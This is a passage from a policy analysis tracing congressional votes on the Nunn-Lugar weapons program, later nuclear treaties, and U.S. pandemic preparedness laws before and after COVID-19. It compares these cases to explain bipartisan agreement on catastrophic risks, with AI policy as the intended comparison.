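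Nunn and Lugar offered their amendment on November 25. The Congressional Record's *Senate Debate on the Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty Implementation Act* (1991) shows that supporters worked hard to keep the amendment from being called aid. Robert Byrd of West Virginia said he had mostly voted against foreign aid and did not want his constituents to mistake the amendment for it. Nunn replied, "I do not consider this aid."

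Malcolm Wallop, a Wyoming Republican, made the main case against the amendment. Money is "fungible," he said, so every dollar the United States spent destroying old Soviet weapons left the Soviet government with a dollar for new ones. He added that the administration itself said the Soviets were violating the treaty banning biological weapons. Joseph Biden of Delaware answered that nobody with a gun at their head would refuse to help unload it because the gunman had broken some other promise.

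Republicans cast all eight votes against the amendment, but 34 of the 42 who voted supported it, as did Wofford. A few hours later the Senate voted 87 to 7 for another $200 million to fly food and medicine to Soviet cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* (1991). House and Senate negotiators then cut the total to $500 million (Los Angeles Times' *Congress Approves Soviet Aid Package*). Bush signed the law on December 12, and the Soviet Union dissolved by the end of the month.

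### What changed in twelve days

| | Nunn-Aspin plan, withdrawn November 13 | Senate votes, November 25 | Law signed December 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the president could spend | $1 billion | $700 million | $500 million |
| For weapons | Shared the $1 billion | $500 million | $400 million |
| For food and medicine | Shared the $1 billion | $200 million, in a separate vote | $100 million |
| Source of the money | Defense budget | Defense budget | Defense budget |

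The Nunn-Lugar amendment differed from the first plan mainly in what it funded. Connie Mack, a Florida Republican who cosponsored the amendment, listed what the sponsors had taken out, including humanitarian aid and the retraining of Soviet soldiers and arms workers. A senator could then truthfully tell voters that all the money was for dealing with weapons, whereas the first plan had included a good deal of ordinary assistance under the defense label. The money still came from the same source, and Aspin had already used the word "defense" in August without convincing Cheney or Dole. The sum fell by half, but the original $1 billion was already a tiny part of a $291 billion defense budget.

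The food vote complicates this explanation. If senators had rejected the first plan because it contained aid, they should also have opposed the food airlift, yet it won slightly more support than the weapons money. Its sponsor, Oklahoma Democrat David Boren, also argued that it was a matter of national security, because hunger could bring down the government that controlled the warheads. The vote therefore doesn't prove that the label was unimportant, but it does show that by November 25 senators no longer feared being seen to vote for food aid to the Soviets.

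One reason is that party leaders had agreed to stop attacking each other over the spending. Dole, who had opposed Aspin's plan in August, was now a cosponsor. He told the Senate that Bush was "getting a little tender" from Democratic criticism that he helped everyone except Americans, and that it would be unfair to criticize him for spending money the Senate had just voted for. Al Gore, then a Democratic senator from Tennessee, agreed that the president should not face partisan attacks over it. This was a real concession by the Democrats, because Wofford's campaign had shown how well such attacks worked.

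Bush's position hardly moved. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the White House supported the new version, but during the debate neither Dole nor Nunn could say so. Nunn had heard only that the administration would not object, which was also its position on the plan that failed. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Assistance to the Former Soviet Union 1991-2001* concludes that the administration played little part in developing or passing the program. Newman (2001), in *The United States Congress and the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program*, calls Congress decisive. Frances Lee's research suggests that the administration's small role may have helped the program win support. Since the president had not asked for it, Democrats could support it without handing him a victory, and Republicans could do so without defending an unpopular record on foreign aid.

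Events in the Soviet Union explain less of the turnaround than the speeches suggest. Biden cited a five-day-old Soviet Defense Ministry warning that groups seeking independence had been stealing army equipment, and Ukraine was about to vote on leaving the union. Visiting Soviet officials also impressed Alaska Republican Ted Stevens and others by pleading for help in person. But the country had been falling apart since August, and Aspin had already built his case on that.

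It is hard to know how much the breakfast and the Harvard study contributed. In a brochure, NTI (2012), the nonprofit that now campaigns for DNA screening, credits Carter's study with persuading the Senate, but Nunn co-founded NTI. Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, found the recollections of people who had worked on the law among the most helpful sources on its origins. People who arrange a briefing before a successful vote are likely to remember it as the turning point. The study does fit Kingdon's theory in another way, because experts had a detailed account of the problem ready when senators wanted one. The researchers had worked on it for six months, starting before the coup, and the Carnegie Corporation, a private foundation, had sponsored the early research.

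### What the money paid for

The law allowed the United States to help the Soviet Union and its successor states destroy weapons, move and store them safely beforehand, and set up safeguards against their spread. Before spending anything, the president had to certify that the receiving government was committed to six things:

1. investing substantial resources of its own;
2. forgoing excessive military modernization and not replacing the weapons it destroyed;
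3. keeping material from old warheads out of new ones;
4. letting Americans verify the destruction;
5. complying with arms control agreements;
6. respecting human rights.

The administration then had to give Congress 15 days' notice. The Defense Department ran the projects, using American technology and technicians where it could. The final law also required recipients to agree to repay some of the cost in natural resources or other materials (Voteview's *Key Vote 102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 274*).

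The conditions were looser than they appeared. When Wallop asked how strictly the president would enforce them, Nunn pointed to the words "committed to" and said the judgment belonged to the president. Biden thought any conditions were illogical because destroying the weapons was in America's interest however the Soviets behaved. But the conditions made the measure easier for skeptics to support. Jesse Helms of North Carolina, one of the most conservative Republicans in the Senate, suggested the requirement for American verification and became a cosponsor, though he missed the vote.

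Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, signed the first general agreement for the projects in June 1992, according to Budjeryn's *Sen. Sam Nunn* (2017). By then the Russian military had already brought home the short-range weapons that senators had worried about most. Newman notes that these weapons had been in 14 of the 15 Soviet republics and were returned quickly and outside the program.

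Nunn-Lugar dealt mainly with long-range weapons. *Nunn-Lugar 25th Anniversary Shows Cooperative Security Worked* (Blanton and Savranskaya, 2016) includes a CIA list from September 1991 that shows 3,429 strategic warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Crews took the warheads off the missiles and bombers and sent them to Russia. They then destroyed the missiles, silos and aircraft, which made it slow and expensive for the three countries to become nuclear powers again. By the end of 1996, none of them had any nuclear weapons.

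The program's other work was more varied. In 1994 American specialists removed more than half a ton of highly enriched uranium, left over from an abandoned Soviet submarine project, from a plant in Kazakhstan. The same year Nunn and Lugar went to the Arctic and watched shipyard workers cut up submarines that had each carried 200 warheads. *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program*, from Lugar's Senate office, credits the program with engaging 58,000 former weapons scientists in peaceful work. Many of those scientists had reason to sell their expertise to others. In 1993 two of Russia's main weapons centers failed to pay their staff for July, and in 1995 a Russian legislator wrote that nuclear specialists were desperate. Some of the program's costs were tiny, such as the $5,000 that a 1996 memo records for lunch, dinner and mementos when Ukraine dismantled one missile and its silo.

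The number of thefts the program prevented is harder to measure. Three days after Bush signed the law, Cheney said that if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their weapons, they could still lose as many as 250. Blanton and Savranskaya point out that none were lost, and give much of the credit to Nunn-Lugar. But Cheney's figure assumed a failure rate, and the Russian officers guarding the warheads had their own strong reasons not to lose any. The case for the program is stronger if it rests on what the crews demonstrably removed and destroyed. The Arms Control Association's *Nunn Lugar's Unfinished Agenda* put the cost of the first seven years at under $3 billion, less than the United States spent on missile defense research in one year.

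### Attempts to cut the program

Congress was less willing to fund ordinary aid to the former Soviet states than to fund securing their weapons. In 1992 Bush asked for the FREEDOM Support Act, which included $410 million in humanitarian and technical assistance for those states and a $12 billion increase in the U.S. commitment to the International Monetary Fund. The Senate passed it by 76 to 20 and the House by 255 to 164. The bill was much larger than Nunn-Lugar, so the label of aid rather than security can't explain the whole difference in support. After Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, they cut aid to the region and singled out Russia. In 1999 Congress kept the total roughly level but moved a large part of it from economic assistance to stopping the spread of weapons.

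Republicans also tried to restrict Nunn-Lugar. In June 1995 the House voted 244 to 180 to cut off money for destroying Russian weapons unless President Clinton could certify that Russia had no offensive biological weapons program. The Moscow Times' *U.S. House Passes Provisional Russia Aid Cut* reports that the sponsor, California Republican Robert Dornan, said he was only asking for assurance. But Clinton could hardly give it, because Russia was widely suspected of having such a program. Wallop had raised the same violation in 1991, when the Senate settled for the softer wording "committed to."

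The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argued for ending the Nunn-Lugar program, calling it a wasteful and dangerous illusion. It conceded, however, that the most stalwart opponents of foreign aid had seen the value of the emergency effort in 1991. Critics argued that the emergency was over, and supporters responded by redefining the program's purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs* describes how an emergency response became part of a broader effort against the spread of weapons. In June 1996, senators debated an amendment to expand the program and help customs officers catch smuggled material, according to the Congressional Record (1996).

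Congress kept providing $300 million to $400 million a year through 1998, despite the House vote and the change of majority. By then the Defense Department had contracts, staff and a list of unfinished projects, much as Peters and Hogwood would predict when public concern produces an organization. Critics also had to explain why Russia should keep specific missiles that Americans were about to help destroy.

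Russia, not Congress, ended the work there. Lugar told the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation that when he visited Moscow in the summer of 2012, the foreign ministry was willing to look for a way to extend the agreement but the defense ministry was not interested. The agreement expired in June 2013.

### Nuclear questions that divided the parties

While Nunn-Lugar continued, other nuclear questions split the Senate. In 2014 Marco Rubio, a Florida Republican, opposed Rose Gottemoeller's nomination to a senior arms control post, and Bergstrom (2014), in *Rubio vs Gottemoeller*, saw this as a departure from an era of serious bipartisan debate about nuclear matters. But the split was decades older. Newman traces the end of a "bipartisan truce" on nuclear weapons to the arguments over missile defense and the first arms limitation talks. The table compares the Nunn-Lugar vote with the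 three best-known disputes since then, counting only senators who voted.

| Measure | President who wanted it | Senate vote | Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn-Lugar amendment, 1991 | None | 86–8 | 34 of 42 |
| Test-ban treaty, 1999 | Clinton (D) | 48–51, with 67 votes needed to approve | 4 of 54 |
| New START treaty, 2010 | Obama (D) | 71–26 | 13 of 39 |
| Iran nuclear agreement, 2015 | Obama (D) | 58–42 to end debate on rejecting it, with 60 needed | 0 of 54 |

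The test-ban treaty would have prohibited all nuclear explosions. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might one day need to test its aging warheads. Lugar, who had persuaded his party to pay for destroying Soviet weapons, voted against the treaty.

Lugar led Republican support for New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. To win Republican votes, President Obama promised to spend about $85 billion over ten years on the American nuclear weapons complex. Two-thirds of the Republicans who voted still opposed the treaty. In 2012 Lugar lost his party's primary to a challenger who criticized his cooperation with Democrats, though voters also complained that he no longer lived in Indiana. New START allowed one five-year extension, which the two governments agreed to in 2021. Russia suspended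 its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

The 2015 Iran agreement lifted economic sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear program. President Obama did not submit it as a treaty, so it did not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but a law passed that spring gave Congress a chance to reject it. Four Democrats joined every Republican senator in trying to reject it, but they fell two votes short of ending debate. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018.

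The parties have sometimes agreed on limiting American weapons as well as on securing dangerous material. The Senate approved the first START treaty, which cut both American and Soviet strategic forces, by 93 to 6 in 1992, and another treaty limiting American and Russian warheads by 95 to 0 in 2003. Republican presidents had signed both treaties and, like Reagan with the ozone treaty, won their own party's support without losing the Democrats.

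It also mattered how much the United States had to give up. On the day of the Nunn-Lugar vote, the Senate approved a treaty on conventional forces in Europe by 90 to 4. Biden told senators that under a companion bill the United States would not have to destroy any equipment, because it could give the surplus, including about 2,000 tanks, to its allies. The Nunn-Lugar amendment required even less of the United States. It put no limit on any American weapon, and because the spending was discretionary, the president could stop it if the Russians cheated. The test ban would have required senators to accept a permanent restriction on their own country and trust that others were complying.

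The remaining difference was the state of the adversary. In 1991 the Soviet government was asking for help with weapons it could no longer afford to look after, so senators could see the money as buying disarmament from a country that had already lost the Cold War. Iran was still a functioning opponent in 2015. Republicans warned that it would use the money freed by lifting sanctions to arm militias, the same argument about fungible money that Wallop had made in 1991. Only seven other senators had voted with Wallop, but in 2015 every Republican senator was on that side.

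The Iran agreement also secured nuclear material. In December 2015 Iran shipped about 11 tons of low-enriched uranium to Russia, many times the weight of the more highly enriched uranium that Americans had flown out of Kazakhstan. The United States had taken the Kazakh uranium from a friendly new government, whereas Iran gave up its stock as part of a bargain with a Democratic president, and Republican opposition did not soften. People who use nuclear policy as an analogy for AI can find a precedent for agreement in Kazakhstan or for deadlock in Iran.

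## Pandemic preparedness before and after COVID-19

For about fifteen years Congress treated pandemics much as it had treated loose Soviet warheads, as a matter of national defense, and the parties hardly disagreed. Congress paid to stockpile medicines, develop vaccines that might never be needed, and train hospitals and health departments. COVID-19 then killed about 1.1 million Americans by May 2023. The Exxon Valdez wreck had led to stronger rules on oil spills, but after COVID-19 the main preparedness law expired in September 2023, and Congress had not renewed it by December 2026.

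### The anthrax letters and the first laws

Weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two Democratic senators. Five people died, and thousands took antibiotics as a precaution. The antibiotics worked, but the country had no specific treatment for smallpox and no licensed vaccine against plague or botulinum toxin. Drug companies had little reason to develop these treatments and vaccines, since the diseases were rare and the government was the only likely customer.

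President George W. Bush proposed Project BioShield in 2003 to guarantee that customer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*, the health secretary could sign a contract up to eight years before a company expected to deliver a drug or vaccine. If the company succeeded, the government had to buy a set amount at a set price. The Senate passed the bill 99 to 0 in 2004, and the House passed it 414 to 2. Congress had already set aside $5.593 billion for ten years of purchases. But it refused Bush's request for a permanent fund that he could draw on without returning to Congress.

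The guarantee attracted few large drug companies. A company received almost nothing until it delivered, so it had to pay for years of development itself. VaxGen, a small California firm, won an $877.5 million contract for anthrax vaccine and struggled to fulfill it.

By 2005 officials were also worried about a strain of bird flu that had killed dozens of people in Asia. That November Bush announced a national pandemic strategy and asked for $7.1 billion, mostly for vaccines and antiviral drugs. The Senate had already approved about $8 billion, proposed by Tom Harkin, an Iowa Democrat. Congress provided $3.8 billion in December and another $2.3 billion six months later. The parties argued about a provision, added by Republican leaders, that shielded the makers of emergency vaccines from most lawsuits. Democrats said it abandoned injured patients.

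Bush's planners also worked out when communities should close schools and cancel gatherings in a severe pandemic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the advice in 2007 to little controversy. The measures that later divided the parties therefore came partly from a Republican administration.

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA) of 2006 brought much of this work together. *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026), by the federal preparedness office ASPR, traces the law to September 11 and Hurricane Katrina. On September 11, some federal medical teams had no clear instructions and waited at staging areas that weren't where people needed them. The act made HHS, the federal health department, the lead agency for medical emergencies. It also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which could pay companies up to half of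 a contract's value as they reached agreed milestones.

Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, wrote the original Senate bill, and the Democrat Anna Eshoo and the Republican Mike Rogers wrote the House bill on BARDA. Disputes over whether the agency could keep records secret had hindered earlier attempts to create it. Negotiators dropped most of the secrecy provisions, according to CIDRAP's *Congress passes public health preparedness bill* (2006), and both chambers passed the act by unanimous consent. Unanimous consent shows only that nobody objected, so it is weaker evidence of support than BioShield's recorded votes.

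Congress renewed the act in 2013 and 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024) links each renewal to the outbreaks before it. After the swine flu pandemic, which mainly affected children, Congress added provisions on children's medical needs, and after Ebola and Zika it added programs on infectious disease.

| Law | Scare before it | Votes | Money |
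|---|---|---|---|
| Project BioShield, 2004 | Anthrax letters | Senate 99–0, House 414–2 | $5.593 billion over ten years |
| PAHPA, 2006 | Hurricane Katrina, bird flu | Unanimous consent in both chambers | $1.07 billion for BARDA over three fiscal years |
| First renewal, 2013 | Swine flu | House 395–29, then 370–28 on the final text | $2.8 billion for BioShield purchases over five years |
| Second renewal, 2019 | Ebola, Zika | House 401–17 on an earlier version, then voice votes in both chambers | About $7 billion in programs |

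ProPublica's *House Vote 56* shows that all 28 votes against the final text in 2013 came from Republicans, while 192 Republicans voted for it. A small group of conservatives therefore opposed the law well before COVID-19, but President Trump still signed the 2019 renewal.

### Money after each scare

Most of the funding also came after scares and usually shrank once they had passed. Federal emergency grants to state and local health departments fell from more than $900 million in 2002 to about $675 million in 2019. Similar grants to hospitals fell from a peak of $515 million to about $265 million. Both cuts were larger after adjusting for inflation. Meanwhile, Congress quickly approved $7.7 billion for swine flu in 2009 and $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014.

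Emergency money could also be slow to arrive. In February 2016, President Obama asked for $1.9 billion to fight Zika, and Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September. Both parties wanted to stop Zika, but an abortion-related dispute over whether Planned Parenthood's partners in Puerto Rico could receive any of the money delayed the bill. In the meantime, the administration paid for the response largely with money left over from Ebola.

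BioShield's funding history shows why Bush had wanted a permanent fund. When the first ten years of money ran out, Congress authorized $2.8 billion for the next five, or $560 million a year, but provided only $255 million in each of the first two years. It doubled that amount after Ebola. Companies can't rely on funding that depends on the latest outbreak when they decide whether to spend a decade on a vaccine.

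Julie Gerberding, who led the CDC under Bush, told a panel that "boom and bust" funding harms readiness, according to Murphy's *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness* (2026). Voters may be partly responsible for the pattern. In a 2009 study of natural disasters and presidential elections, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. They also estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage. The record fits both Downs's account of fading public interest and Peters and Hogwood's finding that new organizations sustain attention to a subject. BARDA kept its staff and contractors between scares, and spending never fell back to the tiny sums of the 1990s.

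### How voters divided in March 2020

Congress at first responded to COVID-19 as it had to earlier outbreaks, but with far more money. In early March 2020 the House approved $8.3 billion by 415 to 2 and the Senate by 96 to 1. Later that month the Senate passed a $2.2 trillion relief law by 96 to 0.

Voters had already begun to divide. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* (Gadarian, Goodman and Pepinsky, 2021) reports a survey of 3,000 adults that the polling company YouGov conducted for the study on March 20–23, 2020, a week after Trump declared a national emergency. Its 38 questions covered what people were doing, what worried them and which policies they supported. The table gives the answers on behavior. The gaps are between people of similar age, income, education and race who lived in the same state and in similar kinds of county.

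| Response to COVID-19 | All respondents | Democrats ahead by |
|---|---|---|
| Washed hands more often | 85% | 9 points |
| Avoided gatherings | 77% | 12 points |
| Avoided contact with others | 66% | 17 points |
| Looked for information about the disease | 55% | 19 points |
| Bought hand sanitizer | 41% | 8 points |
| Quarantined themselves | 36% | 12 points |
| Changed travel plans | 33% | 6 points |
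| Visited a doctor | 5% | No clear gap |

Most Republicans were also avoiding gatherings, but the gap between the parties was nearly always larger than the gap between college and high school graduates, or between families earning $150,000 and those earning $50,000. When the researchers used a statistical procedure to select the best predictors for each of the 38 questions, being a Democrat was selected for 31. The next most common predictor, having only a high school education, was selected for 17. The partisan differences remained after the researchers accounted for local case numbers, local restrictions and the news people followed.

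Republicans also wanted the government to act, but in different ways. They were more likely to support limits on international travel, while Democrats were more likely to support paid sick leave, help with the costs of testing and treatment, and canceling public events. Each party's voters preferred measures close to what their party already favored on borders or social welfare. The researchers found no partisan difference in support for restricting domestic travel, aiding businesses or letting states lead the response.

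People may exaggerate good behavior in surveys, and Democrats may have had more reason to do so. Fan, Orhun and Turjeman (2023), in *A tale of two pandemics*, partly avoided this problem by combining 13,334 survey responses with smartphone location data. They found that the partisan gap lasted from April 2020 to February 2021, even among people at higher risk of dying. Party also predicted support for restrictions better than losing a job or wages did, according to a survey of 6,383 adults in *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

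### Deaths after the vaccines arrived

Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, tested whether the partisan division affected who died. They matched 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to voter records from 2017. They used the deaths in 2018 and 2019 to estimate how many Republicans and Democrats of each age group would normally have died in each county each week, and counted any deaths above that number as "excess" deaths.

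From March 2020 to March 2021, when most adults couldn't yet get a vaccine, deaths were about 19 percent above normal among both Republicans and Democrats. From April to December 2021, when every adult in the two states could get one, deaths were 25.8 percent above normal among Republicans and 18.1 percent among Democrats. After adjustment for age and state, the Republican rate was 0.9 points lower than the Democratic rate in the first period, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and 7.7 points higher in the second.

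The timing of the gap and its greater size in counties with lower vaccination rates by May 2021 suggest that vaccination played a role. But the researchers didn't know which individuals had been vaccinated. The gap was also mainly in Ohio, with little clear difference in Florida, and Democrats had the higher excess death rate among people aged 65 to 74. The study covered only those two states, so it can't establish the national pattern.

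*The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* compares whole counties and reports an earlier gap, with death rates between October 2020 and February 2021 up to three times as high in Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules as in Democratic-leaning counties. Both results could be right. Before vaccines, a person's risk depended heavily on how much virus was circulating nearby, and Republicans and Democrats in the same county shared that risk. Once vaccines were available, neighbors' risks could differ depending on whether they were vaccinated.

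Other health differences between the parties may also have contributed. In *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA*, Elder and O'Brian (2026) followed a group of Americans born mostly between 1977 and 1982. Liberals and conservatives were about equally healthy in 2008–2009, but by 2016–2018 the most conservative members were the least healthy. Between 2020 and 2022, 0.2 percent of the very liberal members died of internal causes such as heart disease or cancer. The rate was about 1.1 percentage points higher among the very conservative, and the gap was not limited to COVID-19 deaths. About half of the earlier widening of the health gap came from people who changed their ideology, because those who became conservative tended to be less healthy. Wallace and colleagues compared each party with its own past death rate, which removes a constant difference in health but not a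 growing one.

### Stockpiles, mandates and the World Health Organization

Most of the preparedness work that both parties supported before 2020 kept that support. Trump's vaccine program, Operation Warp Speed, relied on BARDA and on the emergency approval process that Congress had created with BioShield. The program committed about $18 billion in 2020 and produced vaccines in less than a year. In December 2022, with Biden in office, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which Burr had written with the Washington Democrat Patty Murray. The act created a White House office to coordinate pandemic policy. Members of both parties still support the national stockpile and grants to hospitals, although they disagree about how much to spend.

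Support for developing vaccines has since weakened. In August 2025 Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. canceled 22 BARDA projects, worth almost $500 million, on vaccines that use the mRNA technology found in the main COVID-19 shots. The Trump administration also left the new White House office largely unstaffed that year. Congress had approved both BARDA and the office, but presidents and their appointees decide how to use them.

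The parties disagreed much more about rules that applied to ordinary people. In 2020 Democratic governors generally kept schools and businesses closed longer than Republican governors did. In September 2021 Biden announced that employers with at least 100 workers would have to require vaccination or weekly tests. The Senate voted 52 to 48 to overturn the rule, with two Democrats joining every Republican, and the Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022. By then at least 26 states had passed laws limiting the powers of health officials, so the dispute also left officials with less authority to respond to the next outbreak.

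The parties also split over the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency. Trump announced in 2020 that the United States would leave, accusing the agency of deferring to China. Biden canceled the withdrawal on his first day in office, but Trump ordered it again on the first day of his second term, and it took effect in January 2026. In 2024, all 49 Republican senators urged Biden not to support a WHO pandemic agreement, which they feared would weaken American sovereignty. Republicans had made the same objection to other treaties, so COVID-19 contributed less to this dispute than to the one over vaccines.

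### Where the virus came from

Scientists disagree about how the pandemic began. Many think the virus passed from animals to people at a market in Wuhan, China. Others think it escaped from a laboratory, and suspicion has centered on the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses and had received American money through the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance. By 2023, four American intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned toward an animal source with low confidence, while the FBI favored a laboratory with moderate confidence and the Energy Department with low confidence. The CIA also came to favor a laboratory in January 2025, with low confidence. China has not released the early records that might settle the question.

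Senator Cotton, the Republican who later sponsored the DNA screening bill, suggested in early 2020 that the virus might have come from a laboratory accident. Many journalists and scientists treated this as a conspiracy theory, and Trump's attacks on China made Democrats more suspicious of it. But by 2023, most Democrats and most Republicans told YouGov that the virus probably came from a laboratory. That year the House voted 419 to 0 to declassify intelligence on the virus's origin, after the Senate had agreed without a recorded vote. Members could support releasing the evidence without agreeing on what it would show.

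The argument then spread to research that makes viruses more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. Scientists may make a virus spread more easily between animals, for example, to learn which natural strains to watch. Critics think such knowledge isn't worth the risk of an accident. Before COVID-19 this wasn't a partisan dispute. The Obama administration paused funding for some of these experiments in 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, and the Trump administration replaced the pause with a review process in 2017.

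After 2020, Republicans became the main critics of gain-of-function research. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky repeatedly accused Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, of funding such work in Wuhan. Fauci denied it, and the two disagreed partly over what the term covered. Democrats mostly defended Fauci, whom many Republicans already blamed for closures and mask rules. Paul later proposed an independent board with the power to stop federal grants for risky research. In 2025, Trump suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the order that also covered DNA suppliers.

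Republicans usually resist new regulation, but laboratory safety rules would apply to universities, federal health agencies and laboratories in China, which many Republicans already distrusted. Laboratory safety therefore became a Republican cause without changing the party's general view of government. Not all Democrats took the other side. At a House hearing in May 2024, members of both parties criticized the president of EcoHealth Alliance, and Biden's health department suspended the group's funding two weeks later.

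The dispute may have done little to reduce the danger. In Axios' *A convergence of biological risks*, from August 2026, a former senior HHS official under Trump said that the number of laboratories doing such work had grown despite the political attacks. Ashish Jha, Biden's COVID-19 coordinator, described much the same risk, saying that he worried most about an accidental release from a deliberate weapons program.

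### The lapse of 2023

PAHPA's main authorities expired on September 30, 2023. The same thing had happened twice before, so the expiration alone isn't evidence of a breakdown. The 2006 act authorized money only through fiscal 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (P.L. 109-417)*, and Congress didn't renew it until March 2013, about 17 months late. The next lapse lasted about nine months. The current one had lasted more than 38 months by December 2026.

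COVID-19 caused some of the delay. In August 2023 a group of conservatives led by Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, asked the House speaker not to bring up a renewal unless it cut funding, set up a commission on vaccine liability and required the release of COVID-19 data. Roy also objected to the "empowerment of the federal government in engagement and push of vaccines," according to Axios' *Pandemic prep bill falls victim to COVID politics* (2023). In 2005 it was Democrats who objected to legal protection for vaccine makers.

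The bill also had problems unrelated to the pandemic. The House Energy and Commerce Committee split along party lines in July 2023 because Republicans wanted to address drug shortages separately. The Senate's health committee approved its own version with an entire section on shortages. In December 2024 negotiators put a renewal into a year-end spending package. After Trump's transition team objected to the package's size, Congress removed the renewal along with many other provisions, so it failed without anyone having to vote against pandemic preparedness.

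Congress has kept many of the programs running through annual spending laws and short extensions, which makes the lapse less harmful but also less urgent to fix. Health departments still receive grants but can't count on them for long. Trump has ordered that more responsibility for disaster planning shift to the states, which would have to build up their own supplies.

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, introduced a new renewal bill on November 24, 2026. In the announcement, *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), Trahan talked about measles, flu and local hospitals. Dunn, a physician, mentioned Ebola, a suspected plague incident in Russia and Iran's nuclear ambitions. Neither mentioned COVID-19 or vaccines in their statements, and both described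 preparedness much as Congress had before 2020. Congress had only a few weeks to pass the bill before it would expire at the end of the term.

### Why the deadliest event weakened agreement

The burden of COVID-19 restrictions on ordinary people may have widened the partisan gap but probably didn't create it. Stockpiles cost each taxpayer a few dollars, whereas closures could put a restaurant owner out of business and deprive a family of a year of school. These burdens fell unevenly, and people could reasonably disagree about whether they were justified. But Gadarian and colleagues found a partisan gap in the second half of March 2020, when most Americans had lived with restrictions for a week or less and the CDC had not yet recommended masks.

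By that date Trump and conservative media had been contradicting health experts for weeks, while he was running for reelection. In Canada, by contrast, Eric Merkley, who also studied party cues on climate change, and several colleagues found no members of Parliament playing down the disease in the spring of 2020. They also found that Canadians of all parties took it about equally seriously. Canada had fewer deaths and less polarized politics to begin with, so its leaders' unity may not fully explain the public's agreement.

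Political leaders couldn't always persuade their own supporters. When Trump recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama in August 2021, part of the crowd booed, although his administration had paid for the vaccines. By then many conservatives distrusted the people promoting vaccination. Elder and O’Brian found that people on the right trusted their own doctors less and were less willing to seek care for problems unrelated to COVID-19. PAHPA had depended on both parties trusting federal health officials to use emergency powers sensibly. Most Americans first saw those powers used during the pandemic, and many Republicans disliked how officials used them.

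COVID-19's uncertain origin made it even harder to agree on a remedy. Congress could respond to an oil spill by regulating tankers, but members who blamed the pandemic on a wildlife market, a Chinese laboratory or American health officials would want quite different laws.

In 2014, with Obama in office, Republicans reported more concern about Ebola than Democrats did, which suggests that Republicans aren't naturally less afraid of disease. If a Democrat had been president in early 2020, the parties might have taken different positions on COVID-19. Ebola is a weak test of that idea, though, because it killed only two people in the United States and stopping it didn't require months of school closures.

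## What the agreed cases have in common and where AI differs

COVID-19 killed about 1.1 million Americans and left the parties further apart on preparing for pandemics. In 1991 the Senate voted 86 to 8 to pay for securing and destroying Soviet warheads, though nobody was known to have stolen one. A general explanation of why the parties agree about some catastrophic risks has to account for both outcomes.

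The table compares seven cases on nine features that might explain why some risks won bipartisan agreement and others didn't. Pandemic preparedness has two rows because the parties mostly agreed about it before 2020 and divided afterwards. The AI row describes December 2026. The table has no column for whether a remedy was ready, because nearly every case had one. For example, federal planners had published advice in 2007 on closing schools, but that didn't prevent a fight over closures in 2020.

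| Case | Visible harm | Chokepoint | Cheap substitute | Industry support | Who pays | Foreign or criminal culprit | Change for citizens | President's ownership | Salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening (agreed, no statute) | None, only a reporter's test order | Yes, DNA suppliers | Not needed, checks cost about $15 an order | Yes, from large suppliers | Suppliers and laboratories | Terrorist or rogue scientist | None | Biden and Trump, in separate orders | Very low |
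| Ozone, 1988 (agreed) | Skin cancer, then the Antarctic hole | Yes, a few chemical firms | Expected, not yet on sale | Yes, from 1986 | Chemical firms and customers | None | Small, different spray cans | Reagan, late | High in the 1970s and after 1985 |
| Climate change (split after 1997) | Gradual, hard to tie to one event | No, millions of sources | Costly until the 2010s | No, oil and coal firms opposed limits | Energy producers and users | None, though China's exemption angered senators | Driving, heating, power bills | Mostly Democratic presidents | Low while the split grew |
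| Nunn-Lugar, 1991 (agreed) | None, only warnings | Yes, known weapons sites | Not needed | No industry to object | Taxpayers, from the defense budget | Thieves and hostile states | None | None, Bush stood aside | Low for warheads, high for foreign aid |
| Pandemics before 2020 (agreed) | Anthrax deaths, flu, Ebola | No, but spending didn't need one | Not needed | Yes, the government paid firms | Taxpayers | Terrorists, for anthrax | None | George W. Bush, then others | Short peaks |
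| Pandemics after 2020 (split) | 1.1 million deaths | No | Vaccines, which many refused | Mixed, vaccine makers gained and restaurants lost | Businesses, workers, parents | China or a laboratory, in dispute | Closures, masks, vaccination | Trump, then Biden | Very high |
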